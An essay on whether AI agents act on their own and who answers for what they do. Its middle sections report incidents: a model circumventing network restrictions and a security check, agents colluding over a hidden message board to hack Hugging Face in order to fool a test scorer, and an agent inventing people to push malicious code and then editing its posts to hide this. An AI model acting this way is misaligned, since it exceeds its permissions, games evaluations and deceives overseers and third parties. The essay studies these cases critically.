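Suppose a charity's treasurer tells an agent to check last month's invoices against the bank statement and draft an email to anyone who has charged twice. The scaffold combines her message with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as ones for reading files or running short programs, and sends it all to the model.

The model's first output is only text, a request to list the files in her folder. The scaffold recognises the request, lists the files, adds the list to the text and calls the model again. On the second call, the model outputs a request to read the statement and the invoices. On the third, it writes a program to compare them. The scaffold runs the program, which fails because one invoice has its date in an unusual format. The scaffold adds the error message to the text, and on the fourth call the model writes a corrected program,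 which finds that a printer charged twice for the same leaflets. The fifth call produces a draft email, which the scaffold saves. The sixth produces a summary for the treasurer and no tool request, so the scaffold treats the task as finished and stops.

The treasurer acted once and the scaffold called the model six times. While the comparison program was running, the model was doing nothing on her task, not even waiting for the result. If the scaffold had stopped after the third call and resumed a week later with the same text, the fourth call could have gone exactly as it did. This makes an agent's work easy to reschedule. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a proposal for taking carbon emissions into account when running agents, relies on the fact that users need not watch the intermediate steps after giving an agent a goal.

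On longer tasks, the text may become too long for the model to take in, so the scaffold has the model write summaries or save notes to files that later calls can read. Mistakes can also build up. If each of 50 steps goes right 98 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the failures, the whole task will succeed only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). When Barandiaran and Almendros wrote about this problem in 2024, agents did far worse than people on tests of long tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and one that notices and fixes its errors, as the treasurer's did, can succeed more often than that calculation suggests.

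The scaffold guarantees another call but contains no plan for finding the printer's mistake. In Dretske's terms, the scaffold triggers each step, while the weights and the text so far explain most of why the step is sensible. The model also affects how long the run lasts, because the scaffold continues until the model stops producing tool requests or the run reaches a limit.

### Runs that nobody starts at the time

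The treasurer typed an instruction, but many runs begin without anyone doing so. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code, its programming agent, set up tasks that start on a schedule, when another program sends a request, or when something happens on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One task can have all of these triggers, so an agent might review new code every night and also whenever a programmer proposes a change. The request could also come from a program connected to a water sensor in a cellar. Anthropic notes that tasks on the user's own machine start only if the app is open and the computer is awake, whereas tasks on its servers run even when the user's computer is off.

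A user's absence can also start an agent. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the system detected that its user had been away for more than half an hour. The system had no assigned task and chose its own work, using built-in routines for checking the computer and improving its tools. Its rules prevented it from publishing anything, spending money or making destructive changes.

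OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal agent that stays available through messaging apps. An incoming message can start a run, and so can the agent's own work. For example, when a second agent finishes a job the main agent gave it, that can wake the main agent again. In July 2026 OpenClaw also had a "heartbeat", which by default woke the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic account, day and night. The wake-up message contained instructions to read a checklist, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. If there was no checklist, the model still received the message and had to work out what to do. If the checklist was empty, the software skipped the model call to save money.

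OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* reports that by November 2026 the heartbeat had become an ordinary scheduled job. The software creates this job once, during set-up, and it still runs every 30 minutes by default. The scheduler runs in a separate program, "not inside the model", as OpenClaw puts it. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature, in which a timer sends the agent a repeated instruction whenever the conversation is idle.

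Suppose someone sets up such an agent, keeps the default interval and never touches it again. It will wake every half hour, or 17,520 times a year, without a human act starting it each time. The real number would be somewhat lower, because the software skips or delays a wake-up when the agent is busy. Someone who accepts the Start Button argument can reply that a person set the timer and that each tick is another press of the button. The software even formats the timer's messages as user messages, so a record of the conversation would show the user giving instructions while she was asleep.

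The timer determines when the model runs, but not what it does. At four o'clock the agent might find an urgent email and alert its owner, and at half past it might find nothing and reply with the code. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classes most current agents as reactive because an outside trigger, such as a request or a schedule, starts them. A proactive agent would decide for itself whether the situation called for action. Suppose an assistant receives a serious warning from its user's workplace and a burst of family messages about a school event. The warning should normally come first, but it should wait if the messages say a child is on the way to hospital. A heartbeat agent makes a simple judgement of this kind every half hour, though people chose the interval and usually the checklist.

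### Left alone with no task

Researchers have also run agents without a checklist. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's last output in one cycle became its input in the next. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not usually start conversations. They could not do anything else outside the experiment.

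In seven runs, including all those with GPT-5 and o3, the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent studied how ants find routes, invented a variation on an ant-based algorithm, wrote a program to test it and checked the program for bugs, although it couldn't run it. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One of them, a Gemini agent, wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven, including all those with Claude Opus 4.1, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. No agent in the 18 runs asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its run.

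Szeider concludes that each model has characteristic tendencies, which he attributes to training rather than self-awareness. But three runs per model is very few. He also used settings that made most models vary their answers very little, so it is less surprising that runs of the same model were alike.

His results resemble those of tests in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Two copies of the model talked to each other after an open-ended instruction, such as being told that they had complete freedom. They nearly always began discussing consciousness and their own existence, and many of the conversations drifted into gratitude and spiritual language. Because each copy was replying to the other, even a slight tendency in that direction could have grown with each exchange.

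In these experiments, agents told to do what they want also get a good deal of direction. Szeider told each agent in its prompt that it had "no external task" and could do what it wanted, but also that it was an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration". He added that it existed in cycles, had a lasting memory and had to choose something to explore. An agent that followed these instructions would do something, and the only subject in the prompt was its own strange situation, so writing about its nature was a fairly obedient response.

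Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, used much shorter prompts, such as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." They gave ten models folders of realistic records from public services, including a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing plans. The folders contained problems that the agent could have dealt with, such as missing data and overdue decisions. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it, so no new event could have prompted what it did. Each run allowed up to 50 turns.

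The agents looked at the records in 97 per cent of the 1,800 runs without a task, but they produced a file or set themselves a task in only 19 per cent. In 80 per cent, they wrote nothing and carried on until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files. They could have ended the run at any point by choosing a "finish" action. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, the agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs, though in half of those they had not read the records they were summarising.

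Someone who thinks machines are inert could reasonably cite these results, because most of the agents did nothing useful without a task and only the scaffold kept them going. In about a third of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, as we might expect from a model trained to carry out requests. But it had no way to ask anyone for one, so the researchers had to record those runs as inaction. Most of the models were also small or old, and they differed widely. Gemma 3 never produced anything, while Apertus produced something in 90 per cent of runs, although much of what it wrote was filler.

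In a later test, the prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, worked on at least one of the waiting problems in 87 per cent of its runs, compared with 3 per cent for the nine other models, so the idleness is not common to all language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote something that contradicted the records in 35 per cent of its runs.

The wording and the surroundings probably matter too. Claude Sonnet 4 kept itself occupied in all three of Szeider's runs, but with the other study's shorter prompts it produced a file or gave itself a task in 32 per cent of runs, and in only 11 per cent when the folder was nearly empty. The studies measured different things, so this comparison is rough. No experiment can show what a model does without any prompt, because a model computes only when it is called and every call has to contain something.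 A teenager left alone for a weekend needs no prompt to act, because he will get hungry or bored anyway.

### Which part is the agent?

It is also unclear what counts as the agent in these experiments. One candidate is the weights, which last as long as anyone keeps the file and explain most of how the system responds. But the same weights may be in use in thousands of conversations at once, including some with conflicting aims, such as writing an advertisement and complaining about it. If the weights are the agent, then a single agent is pursuing all these aims at the same time and has no memory of any of them.

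Another candidate is a running copy, meaning the weights as they are run on one particular conversation. This avoids the problem of conflicting aims, but a running copy is short-lived. The treasurer's six calls might have gone to six different computers, in which case no single copy carried out her whole task.

The agent might instead be the character in the text, the "I" that promises to check the invoices. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot's writing should be understood as role play, and that the model can produce many characters. A character can outlast a single call, and even a change of model. Szeider tested this by giving the history of one model's run to a different model and asking it to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a mature human's). Grok rated itself 1 with its own history and an average of 9.3 with Claude Sonnet's. GPT-5 rated itself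 only 3.7 with the same Sonnet history. The ratings are very weak evidence about experience, but they suggest that how the character describes itself depends on both the text and the model.

That leaves the model and the scaffold together, which can remember, use tools and finish a task, and can survive the replacement of their parts. OpenClaw suggests using a cheaper model for the heartbeat, so an agent with one set of notes may run on different models at different times of day. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* supports a similar view. It treats agency as a matter of how a system's parts work together over time, and warns that a system could have a model, memory and tools without being an agent. The combination seems the best answer to a question such as who drafted the treasurer's email, because neither part could have done it alone.

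Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which could just as well run any other program. They conclude that a language model is not an agent on any of these readings, using three conditions that Barandiaran and two other colleagues proposed in 2009. It lacks individuality because people, not its own activity, build and maintain it. It lacks normativity because its goals come from its training and nothing is at stake for it. They think it partly meets the third condition, interactional asymmetry, which requires a system to do some of the adjusting itself. A model only responds to a prompt, but its output becomes part of its next input, and a scaffold can extend this feedback much further. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that talks.

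As they acknowledge, other theories give a different answer. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, a language model can be an agent without a body. A person can read a forecast of rain and take an umbrella without having seen any rain. A model could read the same forecast and tell her to take the umbrella, or send a signal to close her car's sunroof. Floridi accepts even simpler systems as agents. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this is too broad, because an output is not an action unless the system produced it for a purpose of its own.

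As part of their evidence, they wrote that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it, but newer models often stop partway through an answer and correct themselves. This doesn't refute their claim about normativity, because the standard the model applies may still come entirely from its training.

### Six agents with a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) was a more direct test, by a group in Japan that tried to build agents organised around their own survival. The group ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. The agents used several models and a modified version of OpenClaw, so a timer woke them. Each call cost money from a budget, and an agent that spent it all would "die". Each time an agent woke, the scaffold loaded files in which the agent had described itself and how it should behave, and the agent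 could rewrite them for the next time.

The first agent initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and later let the agents change it themselves. An agent could then partly determine when it would next start, which it can't do if only its owner can adjust the heartbeat. The agents also made things that nobody had assigned. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another published a book of its essays, which a stranger bought for five dollars.

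Masumori and colleagues report that their agents shifted from reacting to acting spontaneously, but there are two reasons for caution. They counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a message sent after the timer woke an agent could count. The sharpest rise also came after they changed the agents' instructions. They removed the statement "You have no independent goals" and an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". They admit they cannot separate the effect of this change from anything that emerged by itself.

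No agent earned enough to cover its costs. When it became clear that they would all run out of money, the researchers introduced an allowance of 15 dollars a day. People also created the agents' accounts and repaired the system when it failed. Masumori and colleagues remark that a model that is good at solving a problem it is given is much worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to keep itself running.

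OpenLife probably does most to change the verdict on interactional asymmetry, because the agents could change their own schedules and instructions. It also moves them slightly closer to individuality, because what an agent wrote about itself shaped what it did next. The budget was meant to give the agents something to lose, but it was a rule the researchers made and then relaxed. If an agent had run out of money, its files would have remained, and anyone willing to pay the bill could have restarted it.

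## Have AI systems done things that nobody asked for?

The OpenLife agents had no assigned task, but most AI agents do. A person gives an agent a job, such as repairing a program or looking for weaknesses in software, and may not check on it again for hours or days. If the agent is inert, whatever it does in the meantime is really something that person does with it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both reported agents doing things that the people who started them had not asked for and did not want.

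### How long a task can an AI system finish?

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50 per cent time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

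P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, β measures how quickly P falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 should complete a two-hour task half the time, a half-hour task 80 per cent of the time and an eight-hour task 20 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of about two and a quarter hours. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the margin of error runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where it would start to fail. When METR added a newer Claude model in May, it warned that any value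 above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

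METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent can also run for a very long time without having a long time horizon, for example by checking for urgent emails every half hour for a year.

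METR's time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent can direct itself. METR designed the tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, so someone else has already chosen the task and decided what counts as success. An employee who could do any two-day job her manager gave her, but never did anything without being told, would have a long time horizon.

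### Deciding what is worth doing

Lee notes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and goals may change as people work. METR has started to test this kind of judgement. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take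 much more work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's original chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the real research tasks that AI could complete were much shorter than those on the chart. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from the chart implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic.

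Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted study from earlier in November, in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Even if that is right, it would not show that AI was directing the research, because a system can greatly speed up work while people make every decision about what to study.

On this evidence, agents can do a lot of work on their own once they have an instruction, but they are worse at judging what is worth doing. Even in METR's open-ended tests, people chose the task. Cases where agents went beyond their instructions are more useful for seeing whether they also do things that nobody assigned.

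### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI ran it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The challenge's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub.

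OpenAI's model found a significantly better training method. It then spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet, and submitted the method on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record attempts cited it, including one by another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which credited OpenAI's model.

OpenAI attributed this mainly to the model's persistence. Its earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up on posting to GitHub. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training could improve this. It paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, because steps that each look harmless can lead to a result the user would never have approved.

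People wrote both sets of instructions, so the model did not invent the idea of posting to GitHub. Because the instructions conflicted, we can hardly blame it for following the wrong set. But the conflict does not explain why it worked out a way around the barrier that stopped it from posting.

In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending to get past the check. It told the user it was doing this, so it was not trying to deceive him, but nobody had asked it to get around the check.

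### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods, and OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these included nearly all the tasks involved in what followed.

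*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran their own code on its servers and obtained some private data. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the report after investigating at OpenAI's offices.

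The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as following another agent's assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the others.

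The scorer OpenAI actually used made no such check. As OpenAI points out, all this effort did not improve the agents' scores.

The later investigation makes it hard to believe that the agents were unaware of the hacking, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate also said that the agent he studied was not trying to break things and had been fairly cautious. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Over 90 per cent of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in. A few refused, and one agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of some data because this would be manipulating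 a real person, but no agent told a human what was going on.

OpenAI identified four causes: cheating to get a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. It found that complicated cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. It thinks the unauthorised communication came from other training in which agents were supposed to work together. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs like this one.

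The evidence about the agents' motives may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had six days and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what caused its behaviour, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings.

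### Fake people and a real programmer

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests of seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to solve a challenge inside a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. To see what the models could do, the testers gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

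In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

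According to Scientific American, AISI called the incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task and kept looking for other ways to do it when the obvious ones failed.

AISI also blamed its own test. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The testers also hadn't told the agents not to manipulate people, because they assumed the models' training made this unnecessary. But the mistake in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

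AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent knew the maintainer was real, and that it may at times have thought its actions were part of a fictional test. The maintainer would have been in the same danger either way, but if the agent did think this, it was less like a fraudster than like someone playing a ruthless character in a game without realising that the other players have real money at stake.

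### Did the agents act on their own?

OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". On this reading, the agents acted on their own in the sense that matters for safety. People chose the task, but the agents chose means and smaller goals that nobody had intended, such as gaining access to another company's servers. To prevent the next incident, people need to know what agents will do when a task is difficult, whoever chose the task.

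Someone who thinks machines are inert can reply that every case can be traced to something people did. OpenAI set tasks that its models had never solved, AISI made a mistake in its prompts, and the model that posted to GitHub was following instructions written by the challenge's organisers. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests that a person made the wish, even if they did not want it granted in that way.

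There is good evidence that the set-up mattered. After the break-in, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it normally uses in ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But people's behaviour also depends on their circumstances. If a bank gives its staff impossible sales targets and never checks their work, some of them will probably open fake accounts. Those employees are still committing fraud, even though the targets explain why there is so much of it.

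The two readings can both be right, because one is mostly about who chose the steps and the other is mostly about where the task came from. Samuel could accept that nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, because he allowed that machines have subsidiary intentions. But he thought machines derived these intentions by rules that a programmer had supplied, and no programmer wrote a rule that leads from a practice program to Hugging Face. OpenAI's training unintentionally made the models persistent and rewarded some kinds of cheating, much as training taught the CoinRun network to run to the right.

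Some of the agents' aims are harder to trace back to the task. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather whatever might be useful to the group. Others spent time on unrelated problems and wrote that they were doing so to help their peers. That aim may have come from their training in teamwork, but nobody had given it to them for the test.

These incidents are strong evidence of operational autonomy, because the agents worked for days with nobody guiding them, chose their own steps and reorganised the work when something failed. The incidents also support Wiener's worry that people may find out too late. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July.

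The evidence for self-government is much weaker. Some agents compared their actions with an ethical standard, but this seldom changed them. One agent paused after writing that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A person who gave up her principles so quickly would seem easily led. The agents that refused to take part are better candidates for self-government, since Calderonio's factory could not refuse anything. But they refused other agents rather than the people who had started them, and Calderonio would presumably attribute their refusal to OpenAI's training.

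None of this is evidence of biological autonomy, and some of it suggests the opposite. Several agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, in order to learn more about the system that ran them. One agreed to such an experiment but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and it wrote that fairness required it to go ahead. These agents risked ending their own runs to help other agents cheat on a test, unlike Russell's robot, which would resist being switched off so that it could fetch the coffee.

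## If people start the machine, who answers for what it does?

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI started them. If machines are inert, those people seem to be the only ones who could answer for the break-in. Some philosophers object that a machine that learns may do harm that nobody could have predicted or prevented, and that it seems unfair to blame people for that.

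### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. He starts from the principle that someone is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it. With ordinary objects, this usually gives a clear answer. If someone burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way, she is responsible, because she knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias also describes a case where nobody is at fault. A technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, when a sandstorm hides the ground and the vehicle falls into a hole. In that case, society bears the cost.

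He then considers machines that learn while people are using them. The lifts in a tall office building might learn by trial and error where to wait for passengers. Suppose one leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting worth a lot of money. The manufacturer can point out that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The building's managers did not choose those settings either. In a more serious case, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child.

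Matthias argues that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so an error need not mean that someone designed it badly. He concludes that in more and more cases, nobody has enough control over a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or it could face this gap in responsibility.

Matthias mostly treats moral blame and legal liability together, but a court could make the robot's manufacturer pay for the child's treatment without finding that anyone had done wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps: in blame, in the ability to explain what happened, in the duty of public bodies to answer to citizens, and in the duty to prevent harm. The child's parents could, for example, receive a payment without learning why the robot was galloping.

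### Sparrow's commander

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an officer who sends out an uncrewed aircraft controlled by an advanced AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the AI understood the situation and acted deliberately, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

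Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less they can predict what it will do. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more natural person to blame. When an officer orders long-range artillery to fire, he accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and he is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for the weapons that existed in 2007. But he thinks that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, as shells do not, at some point the commander is being blamed for decisions he did not control.

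That leaves the machine. Sparrow thinks that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can punish only what can suffer. Locking the aircraft in a hangar or destroying it would be punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the machine on learning it was innocent.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can decide whom to shoot but don't fully understand the moral significance of what they are doing. Their officers don't fully control them either, so Sparrow concludes that when a child army kills civilians, nobody is responsible. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone can answer for their deaths, so it would be wrong to use weapons that leave nobody responsible for the people they kill.

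The comparison may count against him. Most people would say the adults who gave rifles to ten-year-olds are responsible for the killings, including those they did not order. They may not have controlled each shot, but they created a danger they had no right to create. We could say the same about a commander who uses a weapon that nobody can control.

### Is pressing the button enough?

Calderonio defends a simpler answer, that whoever presses the button takes full responsibility for what the system produces. In his version of Sparrow's case, the weapon kills the wrong person. He holds the commander responsible because the commander was free not to activate it and could foresee that it might make errors. Activating it was also the last relevant human decision, without which nothing would have happened. Calderonio rejects the comparison with parents because children eventually manage without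 them, while an AI system always needs someone to start it.

This argument does not quite answer Sparrow, who had ruled out an error. A commander might expect a weapon to occasionally mistake a tractor for a tank but have no reason to expect it to kill prisoners to save money. The argument also fits poorly with Calderonio's car factory example, where he admitted that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for a makeshift part she could not foresee might be too much.

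Foreseeing that a machine will make errors is different from foreseeing a particular error. Matthias dismisses the first kind of foresight in a footnote, writing that knowing how well 97 per cent of lifts perform does not help decide who is responsible when one fails. That is too strong, because someone who fires a gun into a crowded square is certainly to blame if she hits someone, even though she can't know beforehand whom she will hit.

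On the other hand, every driver knows that cars sometimes kill people. If a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van, we do not usually blame her just because she chose to start the car. She and the woman with the gun both acted freely, and both knew that someone might get hurt. They differ in how likely the harm was, what they could have done to prevent it, and whether they had a good enough reason to take the risk. Someone who starts an AI agent could be in either position. So it matters that a team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board weeks before the break-in. Its staff would have started the agents in any case, but the warning gave them a reason to take more care.

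Calderonio's rule also works poorly when several people are involved. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage appointments. A receptionist asks it to free up some time on Thursday, and it cancels a patient's urgent scan. She made the last human decision, but she may know less about the agent than anyone else involved, and she cannot change what it has permission to do. A manager at the hospital decided that it could cancel scans without asking. The developer may have seen it do something similar in tests. It would be strange to hold the receptionist fully responsible and the manager and developer not responsible at all.

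Calderonio himself raises the further difficulty that a person may start a system whose effects appear months or years later. He is inclined to think she is still responsible, but admits that this kind of responsibility does not fit easily into the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

His argument is more convincing as a claim about who should explain and compensate than as a claim about who deserves blame. Someone who starts a risky machine owes other people an explanation for starting it, even if it turns out she did nothing wrong.

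### Calling AI a tool

Another response is to stop describing AI systems as agents at all. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) replies to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She thinks agents need forethought, intentions and self-reflection, and that machines currently lack these. She cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who want AI systems to be intelligent tools that help people flourish, not proxies for human agency. She mainly wants people to keep control of their own purposes.

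In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that an AI system is a tool made by people with their own interests, often commercial ones. He argues that treating the system as a moral agent makes it easier for those people to avoid responsibility.

In 2024, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer whose grandmother had died that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

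Wasserziehr's worry is reasonable, but it does not show that AI systems are not agents, since a company might benefit from people believing something true. His argument is better understood as advice about how to talk about AI, and it depends on whether calling AI an agent shifts blame away from people.

### An experiment with a bank robbery

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) provides some evidence about this. In five online studies, people in Britain and the United States read a short story in which an AI system hacks into accounts at a bank and steals millions of dollars. Fifty people took part in the first study and about 160 in each of the others. Participants rated how far each party had caused the loss and how much it was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could give both parties a high score.

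In the second study, different groups read different versions of the story. In one, a user called Henry Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into the bank. In another, he told it only to "generate money quickly", and it chose to rob the bank. In the last, he just mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided to seek money and power for itself. The table shows the average ratings.

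| What the user did | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Told the AI to make money | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Mentioned his need for funds | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the crime, but whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. They seem not to share Arthur Samuel's view that where a machine's aims came from matters most. They also blamed Brown about as much when he mentioned his campaign without asking the AI to do anything as when he asked it to make money.

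Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the bank. Participants rated this person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

Another study added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. In one version, the company knew from its tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway. In the other, it had not done the tests. People rated the company as a major cause of the loss in both versions. Adding the company lowered the ratings for the user but hardly affected those for the AI.

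In the final study, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his average blame score fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing as before.

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people continued to hold humans responsible even when the AI played the main role. But Matthias claimed that blaming those humans might be unfair, and a survey can show only that people blame them.

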